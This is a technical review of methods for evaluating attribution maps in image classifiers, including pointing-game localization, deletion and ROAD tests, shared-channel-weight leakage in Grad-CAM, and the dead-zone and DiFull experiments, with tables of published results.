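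In some networks, blurring a fine attribution map improves its score on a localization test. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) ran the grid pointing game on 2 × 2 grids of confidently classified images. Integrated gradients, computed at the pixels of a VGG19, put almost as much positive score outside the right image as inside it. After smoothing with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was about 64 pixels, the same maps beat Grad-CAM. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.3 to 0.78, so the images that were hard for one method were more often hard for the other. This suggests that the fine maps already contained much the same information as the Grad-CAM maps.

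Blurring doesn't always help. It improved gradient times input on VGG19 but not on a VGG19 with batch normalization, which recentres activations around zero. Rao and colleagues think this recentring effectively randomizes the sign of each contribution. If so, a local average no longer shows whether the evidence was for or against the class.

They also found that much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from the layer at which people apply it. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last grid, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When they applied integrated gradients and gradient times input to the same grid, both methods localized about as well as Grad-CAM.

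The grid test also has a weakness, because a network may use features in a picture of one dog breed as evidence for another. Rao and colleagues therefore also built networks in which the other images in the grid cannot affect the output.

### Boxes and exact outlines

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows how much the choice of test matters. They tested 13 methods on eight networks, though two attention-based methods ran only on ViT-B/16. Every test used the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Each map explains the network's predicted class.

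In the pointing game, the target was the smallest rectangle around each outline. These boxes cover 59 percent of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. A 7 × 7 map can peak only at its 49 cell centres, and a box of average size contains more than half of them.

The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, a pixel-level method that computes gradients for many noisy copies of the image and takes their variance.

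| Network | Grad-CAM: peak in box | VarGrad: peak in box | Grad-CAM: share in outline | VarGrad: share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
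| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a random map. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, including the two EfficientViTs, whose linear attention misplaces Grad-CAM's peak. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance was largely an artifact of the boxes.

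The table supports a weaker conclusion. VarGrad already matched or beat Grad-CAM on four of those five networks when the test used boxes. The stricter test lowered the scores and narrowed some large gaps, but it changed the order of the two methods only on MobileViT-v2.

The fall from 1.00 also has two causes, because the stricter test uses the outline instead of the box and counts the whole map instead of only its peak. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives attribution rules from game theory, helps to separate them because it ran the pointing game against exact outlines. Grad-CAM scored 0.87 on ResNet-50 in that test. In the August benchmark, it scored 0.98 in the pointing game against boxes, and a 0.58 share of its map fell inside the outline. The two studies used different images and network weights, but most of the fall seems to come from counting the whole map.

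Interpolation accounts for some of the score outside the outline. If all the cells on an object of $k \times k$ cells have the same score and all other cells have zero, bilinear enlargement leaves $(1 - \tfrac{1}{4k})^2$ of the total score on the object. This share is 0.84 for an object of 3 × 3 cells, about the average size in this benchmark, so a map that was perfect at the level of cells would lose around 16 points. Grad-CAM lost 40 or more, so much of the remaining loss probably comes from cells outside the object that had high scores before enlargement, some of them perhaps because the network uses the background.

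Nishankar and colleagues similarly warn about sparseness, a measure of how concentrated a map's scores are. A method that works on a 7 × 7 grid or on large image regions can look more selective than a pixel-level method only because its units are bigger.

### Comparing maps at the same granularity

The pointing game also needs a rule for ties. Quantus, the software used in both studies, can count a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. Ties are rare in a pixel-level map, but LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar colour, and give every pixel in a patch the same score. With 80 superpixels per image, more than 1,000 pixels typically shared the highest score, and only one of them had to lie on the object for a hit.

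An appendix to *Playing the Network Backward* measures the effect on 565 ImageNet-S images. The second column gives the scores when the test picks one of the tied pixels at random. The third gives the scores when the test first averages every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels.

| Network and method | Any tied pixel counts | One pixel drawn | Averaged to 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
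| ViT-B/16, LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| ViT-B/16, LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| ViT-B/16, input gradient | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.382 |
| VGG-16, LIME | 0.972 | 0.826 | 0.899 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.920 |
| VGG-16, LRP-γ | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50, KernelSHAP | 0.965 | 0.825 | 0.912 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.959 |

A superpixel method ranked first on all three networks under the lenient rule, but on none of them after averaging. On VGG-16, the gap between Grad-CAM and LRP-γ (a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives extra weight to positive contributions) shrank from 14 points to about one, so nearly all of it had come from granularity.

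Part of the general rise in the last column comes from the tie rule, which still applies after averaging. Every map now has a peak of 256 pixels, and any of them can score the hit. One attention-based method whose map was already constant on 16 × 16 patches scored 0.878 before and after averaging, but only 0.784 when the test drew a single pixel. A gain of nine or ten points may therefore come entirely from the larger peak. LRP-γ's gain of 22 points on VGG-16 is too large for that, which suggests that its evidence was in roughly the right place but its highest pixel often wasn't. The plain gradient on ViT-B/16 gained only two points, so a coarser grid doesn't greatly improve the score of every noisy map.

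### Removing pixels in order of score

Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of attribution score, highest first, and tracks the class score. A good map makes the class score fall steeply, which gives a small area under the curve. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Both tests are meant to measure faithfulness without using the object's location.

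In the constructed example, deleting 18 percent of the pixels removes the whole object when the coarse map sets the order, but 23 percent of it, scattered as single pixels, when the fine map does. A network can often make up for such small gaps because neighbouring pixels are similar. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the effect of the removed region's shape alone. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained the classifier on the damaged images. With half of each image removed, accuracy was 71 percent for single pixels and 28 percent for rectangles. With 90 percent removed, it was 62 percent and 5 percent. Neither method uses any information about the network, yet the rectangle would look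 like a much better explanation in a deletion test.

Average drop and average increase, which came into use with Grad-CAM++, keep the highlighted part of the image instead of removing it. The test rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it. If $Y_i$ is the probability of the class for image $i$ and $O_i$ is the probability after the multiplication, then

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i},$$

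and average increase is the share of images with $O_i > Y_i$. A map of all ones has an average drop of zero, which is a perfect result, so wide maps have an advantage. Suppose only the central cell of a 7 × 7 map has a score. Enlarged with the bilinear kernel, the map lets through about 2 percent of a uniformly bright image. With a Gaussian kernel two cells in standard deviation, as Kim and colleagues proposed, it lets through 43 percent. The score behind both maps is the same. A fine noisy map has a different problem, since it multiplies the photograph by speckle and may destroy the shapes that the network needs.

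Removing pixels at random avoids having to choose which to remove first, but the resulting test may not distinguish between attribution methods. Nishankar and colleagues used faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of 224 input values and checks whether sets with higher total scores cause larger drops in the model's output. Every method's average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). This is probably because small random samples from across a map have similar total scores, whatever the map looks like.

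### Blanked pixels are unnatural inputs

Software can't remove pixels from an image, so it replaces them with other pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting errors missingness bias. They blacked out random 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs. With half of the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and jigsaw puzzle, which the pattern of black squares could suggest.

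Removing the least relevant patches first also changed the network's prediction quickly. With a quarter of the image gone, its new predictions had little connection to the original class. In a deletion test, this would look like evidence that the removed patches mattered.

The bias also affects attribution methods that rely on removal. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight colours for the missing regions. The top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

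Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they can run on the tokens of the remaining patches alone. With patches removed this way, a small vision transformer mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. However, the method can only remove whole patches, so it can't test detail finer than 16 × 16 pixels.

Map resolution determines the pattern of pixels that a deletion test removes. The test cuts one or two large holes for a smooth 7 × 7 map and thousands of tiny ones for a noisy pixel-level map. If the tiny holes disrupt the network's prediction more, the noisy map gets the better score for a reason unrelated to its content. This effect counteracts the advantage smooth maps get from removing whole regions, and which effect is larger may well depend on the network.

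### The shape of the hole can reveal the class

One answer to missingness bias is to retrain the network on damaged images. The best-known version, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-scoring pixels from all training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy is evidence that the map is accurate. Jain and colleagues confirmed that training with missing patches makes a ResNet-50's predictions much steadier.

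Retraining creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which the object is on the left for one class and on the right for the other. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. The retrained network then predicts the class from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

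They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after removal and filling. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy the retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third can offset the second, but it is zero if all the removed pixels have the same fixed colour, because the network can then work out the mask from the image.

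Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values from the photographs. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

They hide the missing pixels by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for the four adjacent ones, 1/12 for the diagonal ones), solving the resulting equations together and adding a little noise. This made the test more consistent. With a fixed fill colour, the ranking of eight methods by removing the most relevant pixels first had no correlation with the ranking by removing the least relevant first (−0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also agreed well (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so they dropped the retraining, which cut the computing time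 by 99 percent. They call the resulting method Remove and Debias, or ROAD.

ROAD's filling is probably harder to detect in small holes than in large ones. Rong and colleagues used randomly scattered pixels to check that the filling was hard to detect. But a hole from a 7 × 7 map is at least 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, and averaging from its edges would leave a smooth patch that a network could easily detect in a textured photograph.

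### Blurring a map improves its score

Song and colleagues found that ROAD doesn't remove the advantage of smooth maps either. They took existing maps and either blurred them slightly or replaced each score with the highest in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Neither step has access to the network. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, such a step cannot add information about the network to the map. It lowered accuracy anyway, and so improved the map's score, in most of the 81 comparisons they made for each combination of test and step:

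| Test | Highest of 3 × 3 | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Many of the individual differences were small, and Grad-CAM's results were inconclusive, which makes sense because its maps were already smooth. Even without added blur, smoother masks were associated with lower accuracy under ROAR. A linear fit across methods explained 82 to 95 percent of the variation, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

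A map may deserve its better score after blurring. The inequality limits how much information a map contains, not how easy it is to use, and a test that ranks single pixels can't use evidence hidden by noise. Rao and colleagues give a reason why blurring might reveal this evidence. In a piecewise linear network, ignoring bias terms, the contributions of all the pixels in the receptive field add up to the class score, so a local sum may mean more than any single pixel. But the random rectangles contain no evidence about the network, and they show that a test can favour a map for its shape alone.

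Researchers still use ROAD to address leakage through the mask. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD results for three ImageNet classifiers because the shape of the removed pixels can leak information in ordinary insertion and deletion tests. Song and colleagues recommend publishing the smoothness of each method's maps next to such results. Scoring random maps blurred to the same smoothness would be a more direct control. If a method can't beat these maps, its score shows only that it removes large connected regions.

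## Scores on image regions the model cannot use

Attribution maps can misplace scores even before software enlarges them, for two reasons. First, a cell responds to its whole receptive field, but the map shows its score over the cell's much smaller footprint. The second reason is specific to Grad-CAM and its relatives, which compute one weight per channel and apply it at every cell, including cells the rest of the network does not use.

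### What a cell responds to

The receptive field includes every pixel that can change a cell's value, however slightly, so researchers often call it the theoretical receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive its position in the input in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Cell $u$, counting from zero, responds to pixels $uS - P$ through $uS - P + r - 1$, where $r$ is the width of the receptive field, $S$ is the product of all the strides and $P$ is the accumulated padding, in input pixels. Padding is the border of zeros that a layer adds around its input so that its window fits at the edges.

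Most of those pixels hardly matter. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure a pixel's influence by the derivative of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is not negligible. (Usage varies: *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) applies the same term to the theoretical field.)

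In their simplest case, a row of pixels passes through $n$ layers that each add up two neighbouring values. The derivative for a pixel is then the number of paths from that pixel to the cell, which is a binomial coefficient. Four layers give 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Pixels near the centre have many paths and pixels at the edge have one, and as layers accumulate the shape approaches a Gaussian. For windows of width $k$ with equal weights, its standard deviation is

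$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}} .$$

Twenty layers with 3-wide windows have a theoretical receptive field of 41 pixels, but the standard deviation of the influence across it is 3.7 pixels, so nearly all the influence comes from the middle 15. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers $n$ and the effective field in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the effective field covers a smaller share of the theoretical field in deeper networks.

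The derivation assumes layers without strides or nonlinearities, but trained networks show the same gap. Luo and colleagues trained a 16-block ResNet, which halves resolution four times, to label street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after, when it covered roughly 7 percent of the theoretical field's area. This network's cells are 16 pixels apart, so the effective field after training is still more than nine footprints wide. Strides also enlarge the effective field. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) found that the effective field's size in ResNet-50 grows from one stage to the next by roughly the stride.

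Padding matters most at the border. In ResNet-50, $r = 483$ and $P = 239$, so the field of the first cell runs from pixel −239 to pixel 243. More than three quarters of its area is padding.

Padding can also push a border cell's effective field inward. Counting paths through three layers with 3-wide windows and equal weights shows how. A cell in the middle of a long row has 7 paths to the pixel directly beneath it, and 6, 3 and 1 to the pixels one, two and three steps away on either side. For a cell at the end of the row, paths that pass through the zero padding contribute nothing, so the counts become 4, 5, 3 and 1. The second pixel now has more influence than the one directly beneath the cell. Adding more layers moves the peak further inward.

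### A decisive pixel with no score

Suppose the last three layers of a network work on a 7 × 7 grid, and each layer shifts every value one cell to the right. The image is black except for one bright pixel, 10 pixels from the left edge, which the earlier layers register in the first cell of a row. After the three shifts, the value is in the fourth cell. The network averages the grid to get its class score, so CAM correctly gives the whole score to the fourth cell.

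Bilinear enlargement then produces a peak between pixels 80 and 143. The highlighted area is completely black. The bright pixel gets a score of exactly zero, although blackening it would change the output. Gradient times input, computed at the pixels, would mark the bright pixel.

A trained network is unlikely to contain such a neat shift, but nothing in its architecture rules one out. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, looked for displacement in real networks. They took one cell at a time, altered the image in 500 small steps to drive its activations towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, and others on the body and the surrounding background. In face recognition, the top row of cells responded to the pixels it covers in a 34-layer network, but to the centre of the face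 in networks with 50 and 101 layers.

Zhang and Günther conclude that cells in deep networks don't represent fixed image regions and that CAM-based maps are therefore unreliable. The path counts for a padded network predict the inward shift of the top row, so padding may explain part of it. However, their evidence consists of selected cells for one photograph per task. Their procedure also finds only one way to silence a cell, which may not reflect how much each pixel contributes to its value.

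Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, offers numbers for many images. In a network that ends in an average and one linear layer, that layer can also score each cell separately, as in CAM, so you can ask which class each cell would predict by itself. Karjauv counted the ImageNet photographs in which at least one cell outside the object's box predicted the object's class, then covered the object and counted again:

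| Network | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |

Background cells predicted the object less often overall after Karjauv covered it, and the fall roughly estimates how often they take their evidence from the object through their receptive fields. The fall is about 6 points for ResNet-50 and 31 for EfficientNet, so displacement seems to differ a lot between convolutional networks. The estimate is rough because a covered object is also an unnatural input, and for some classes the background cells predicted the object more often after it was covered. Covering the background had almost no effect on ResNet-50's object cells, of which 33.7 percent predicted the right class before and 33.5 percent after.

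### One weight for a whole channel

Shared channel weights cause a different error, even when every cell responds only to the pixels beneath it. Suppose a channel has two cells with activations 1 and 2, and the output depends only on the first, $y = A_1$. The gradient is (1, 0). Grad-CAM averages it to get a channel weight of 0.5 and multiplies both activations by that weight. The first cell scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, although the second has no effect on the output.

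Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed leaving out the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij} .$$

In the example, the scores are (1, 0). Draelos and Carin point out that the same formula applied to the image's pixels would be gradient times input.

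Averaging the gradients can also make evidence against a class look like evidence for it. If the output were $y = 3A_1 - A_2$, the same activations would get HiResCAM scores of 3 and −2, which sum to the output, 1. Grad-CAM's weight would be 1 and its scores 1 and 2, so the cell that lowered the output would get the higher score.

Draelos and Carin prove that, in a network ending in exactly one fully connected layer, HiResCAM's scores are the terms the network adds up to get the class score, apart from a constant bias. The proof does not hold for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG. It also covers only the scores of the cells, not their enlargement to the size of the image. Draelos and Carin consider enlargement acceptable because convolutional networks usually preserve spatial relationships, but Zhang and Günther dispute this assumption.

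The choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM makes no difference at the last grid of an ordinary ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet, because both methods reduce to CAM there. The problem arises in networks that apply different weights to different positions, and when someone applies Grad-CAM to an earlier layer.

Draelos and Carin replaced the averaging step in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that they could compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM where the two methods differ. They trained both networks on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and showed crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71 percent of judgements and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14 percent. For potted plants, they called the Grad-CAM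 map bigger in 22 percent and the HiResCAM map bigger in 68 percent.

Grad-CAM also matched the objects' true outlines slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8 percent on the ResNet-34, against 29.1 percent for HiResCAM. But only HiResCAM is exact at the level of cells in these networks, so anyone choosing between the two by a localization test would have chosen the wrong one. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM does well because it expands the map beyond the places the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. In chest scans, the same expansion made a network appear to base findings about the lungs on the heart and the body wall.

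### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

The distance between a Grad-CAM map and a HiResCAM map measures how much they differ, but it doesn't prove that either map gives a nonzero score to pixels the model cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed that this can happen with CAM-based methods, using networks that provably ignore part of the image.

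They began with a theorem about an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a max pooling layer and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. All other weights, including the filters, are random draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at cell $(i, j)$ satisfies

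$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \; \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert_2 ,$$

where $m$ is the patch of the image that the cell responds to, and the grid measures $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after. The bound is positive for any patch that is not completely black. Nothing in it depends on whether the cell is in the half that the output reads or the half that it ignores.

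The average score in the theorem is positive only because Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each channel's weight is as likely to be negative as positive in an untrained network, so the scores average zero before the ReLU. In any one random network, an active cell in the ignored half has an even chance of a zero score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only networks at initialization, so they also tested a trained one.

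For this they modified VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. They removed its last pooling layer, which leaves a final grid of 14 × 14 cells. They then fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer, so only the top five rows can affect the output.

The five rows of cells depend on much more than the top five fourteenths of the image. The formulas of Araujo and colleagues give this network a receptive field of 196 pixels, a stride of 16 and a padding of 90. The fifth row of cells therefore covers pixel rows −26 to 169, counting from zero. None of the cells that the network uses depend on the last 54 pixel rows, which make up 24 percent of the image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this region the dead zone.

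Losing a quarter of the image reduced the network's accuracy only slightly. After training on ImageNet, it classified 66.5 percent of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the mask. According to the paper, the drop was small because objects in ImageNet images tend to be centred.

They then made two sets of 100 images with an animal in the dead zone and another of the same kind above it:

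- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class.
- STACK-GEN consists of pictures from an image generator, with prompts that asked for one animal stacked on top of another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cropped them so that one of the two animals was mostly in the dead zone.

A method that marks whatever looks like the predicted animal will mark both, although only the upper one can have affected the prediction. For each enlarged map $\Lambda$, they computed the share of its norm in the dead zone,

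$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead zone}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared scores. The table gives the averages, multiplied by 100. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (2025) later added the row for Opti-CAM.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
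| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

All the methods except HiResCAM multiply each channel by one number and differ only in how they choose it. Ablation-CAM, for instance, removes a channel and measures how much the class score drops. A better estimate of a channel's overall importance evidently doesn't help much, because the error comes from applying any single number to the whole channel.

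These figures are ratios of L2 norms, expressed as percentages, not shares of the total score. A map with the same score at every pixel would get $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49 percent. Grad-CAM's mean of 22.7 percent is less than half of that, though its results varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points. These two numbers imply that the dead zone held about 7 percent of the sum of squared scores on average, compared with 24 percent for a uniform map. Grad-CAM therefore favours the part of the image that the network can use, but still gives some score to the dead zone. EigenCAM, which takes the main pattern in the activations and doesn't use the class score, does worse than a uniform map.

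### What the dead zone isolates

The leaked scores come entirely from shared channel weights. The fifth row of cells is centred at about pixel row 72, and bilinear interpolation spreads its scores only as far as row 87, more than 80 rows above the dead zone. All the score in the dead zone therefore belongs to cells whose values the network doesn't use to compute its output, so the receptive fields of those cells don't matter either.

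The same reasoning applies to ordinary convolutional networks. Bilinear interpolation spreads a cell's score up to one cell spacing from the cell's centre, which is 16 pixels here, while the theoretical receptive field extends 98 pixels from the centre. The spread from a cell that the network uses therefore stays inside that cell's receptive field, and it can produce leakage in the strict sense only if something truncates the receptive field.

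The experiment understates the problem in one respect. The network ignores nine of its 14 rows of cells, or 64 percent of the grid, but $\mu$ covers only the bottom 24 percent of the image. Any score that Grad-CAM gives to the rows just below the fifth is also unjustified, because the network ignores those cells too. $\mu$ excludes these scores because the pixels at those positions can still affect the output through the receptive fields of the rows above.

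HiResCAM's map is zero from pixel row 88 down, but rows 88 to 169, which make up 37 percent of the image, can change the prediction. If the effective receptive field is as wide as the one Kim and colleagues measured in VGG-16, with a standard deviation of about 33 pixels, then about 30 percent of the influence on the fifth row of cells comes from below row 87. Giving these pixels a score of zero is the opposite error to leakage, and $\mu$ cannot detect it, because a map that was zero everywhere except at the top edge would also score 0.0.

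HiResCAM's result was also certain before the experiment, because the gradient is exactly zero at any cell with no connection to the output. Gradient times input never leaks for the same reason. This holds even though the masked VGG has three fully connected layers and Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't apply to it.

It is harder to establish how much of its score Grad-CAM misplaces in an unmasked VGG. The network uses every cell, with weights that vary by position, so a positive score is not provably wrong in any region.

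### Grids of images with the connections cut

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, took a similar approach but tested a wider range of methods. They built on the grid pointing game, in which a score outside the target image could be correct because the network processes the whole grid. Their DiFull test rules this out by passing each of the four images through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own classifier, which receives only that image's cells. The other three images cannot affect that classifier's output, much as later tokens cannot affect an earlier prediction in a text generator.

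They also put two images of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A method that responds to the class's appearance will mark both, even though the classifier for the top left corner has no connection to the bottom right. They computed 2,000 maps per method, using only images the network classified with at least 99 percent confidence. The first study used VGG11 and ResNet-18, and the extended version found similar results on the deeper VGG19 and ResNet-152.

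| Methods | Result on DiFull | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients | Near-perfect | The gradient is zero on disconnected images |
| Layer-CAM | No marking of the repeated class | It gives each cell its own weight |
| Occlusion | Good, slightly worse on coarse grids | Covering a disconnected image changes nothing, but a window can overlap two images |
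| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | Worse than on the ordinary grid test | They mark both images of the repeated class |
| RISE | Poor | It covers random areas, and pixels get credit for sharing a mask with relevant ones |

Grad-CAM failed even on the ResNets, where it normally equals CAM. The two are equal when the network averages over the whole grid, but each DiFull classifier averages over only a quarter of it. The gradient is constant inside that quarter and zero outside, but Grad-CAM applies each channel's weight to all four images. If the two images of the repeated class have equally strong activations, at most half the score can fall on the correct one.

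Layer-wise relevance propagation also did well, but Rao and colleagues caution that its scores depend on how a network is implemented as well as on what it computes. In principle, the method could therefore assign relevance to the disconnected images in another network with identical outputs.

In DiFull, bilinear interpolation does leak scores into neighbouring images, because the cut connections end each receptive field at the image's border. Rao and colleagues attribute the small losses of gradient methods at coarser layers to this leakage. If all 7 × 7 cells of one image have the same score, only about 4 percent of the total crosses the border.

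A second test, DiPart, restores some of the connections by passing the whole grid through the convolutional layers together and separating only the classifiers. A neighbouring image can therefore affect the output through receptive fields that cross the border. The results were very similar to DiFull's, although gradient methods gave slightly more attribution to neighbouring images when Rao and colleagues applied them at layers further from the classifier. ResNet-152 has a theoretical receptive field of 1,507 pixels, more than three times the grid's 448-pixel width. If all of that field mattered equally, DiPart's results should have looked much more like the ordinary test's, so their similarity to DiFull's is consistent with much smaller effective receptive fields.

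Both tests detect only scores on the wrong image. As Rao and colleagues note, the tests do not measure whether the scores within the right image are correct, so a map that covered that image evenly would pass.

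## Attempts to compute finer maps

HiResCAM weights each cell separately, which avoids giving scores to cells that the network doesn't use, but its map for a ResNet-50 still has only 49 cells. Interpolation can't add detail about the network, so a finer map needs another source of detail. Researchers have tried running the network on more copies of the image, using its earlier layers, changing the interpolation kernel, and taking edges and colours from the photograph. Using the photograph produces the sharpest maps, but it also raises the most doubt about whether the detail describes the network at all.

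### Running the network on enlarged copies

CAMERAS, the method of Jalwana and colleagues, still uses the last grid but shows the network a bigger picture:

1. Enlarge the image in steps until it is about 1,000 pixels wide. Their experiments use seven steps.
2. Run the network on each copy, and discard the copy if the predicted class has changed.
3. For each remaining copy, record the last grid's activations and the gradient at every cell.
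4. Resize both to 224 × 224 with bilinear interpolation and average them over the copies.
5. Multiply the average activation by the average gradient at each pixel, add up the channels, set negative values to zero and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

When the image is enlarged to 1,000 pixels wide, ResNet-50's last grid has 32 × 32 cells, spaced about 7 original-image pixels apart instead of 32. The 483-pixel receptive field covers only about 108 original pixels. These cells hold finer information about location, and all of it comes from the network.

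CAMERAS improved localization much more on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. In the pointing game on about 50,000 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, it scored 69.9 percent on ResNet-50, against 57.3 for Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, it scored 55.4 against 54.2 on COCO and 86.2 against 86.6 on the PASCAL VOC photographs.

Jalwana and colleagues present cell-by-cell gradients as one of the advantages of CAMERAS over Grad-CAM. But on a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM reduces to CAM, and CAMERAS reduces to an average of CAMs computed on enlarged copies of the image, so the gain there must come from the enlarged copies.

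The drawback is that the averaged map describes several inputs, and only one of them is the original image. Jalwana and colleagues justify the averaging with a lemma that bilinear interpolation is more accurate when it starts from a finer grid. This justification holds only if all the copies sample the same underlying map. A network trained on 224-pixel photographs may use different evidence in an enlarged copy, where a dog's nose fills most of a receptive field, even if it still predicts "dog".

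### Using earlier layers

ResNet-50's conv2 stage has 56 × 56 cells, only four pixels apart, but Grad-CAM works poorly on such layers. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its localization got progressively worse at earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, where receptive fields are smaller and channels respond to local features. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so a channel that responds to vertical edges highlights both those of a cat and those of the fence behind it.

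LayerCAM, introduced in 2021, gives each cell its own weight, the positive part of its gradient:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)\, A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

This is the HiResCAM formula without the negative gradients. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) credits LayerCAM and a related method, Relevance-CAM, with showing that early layers contain finer but noisier information about the class.

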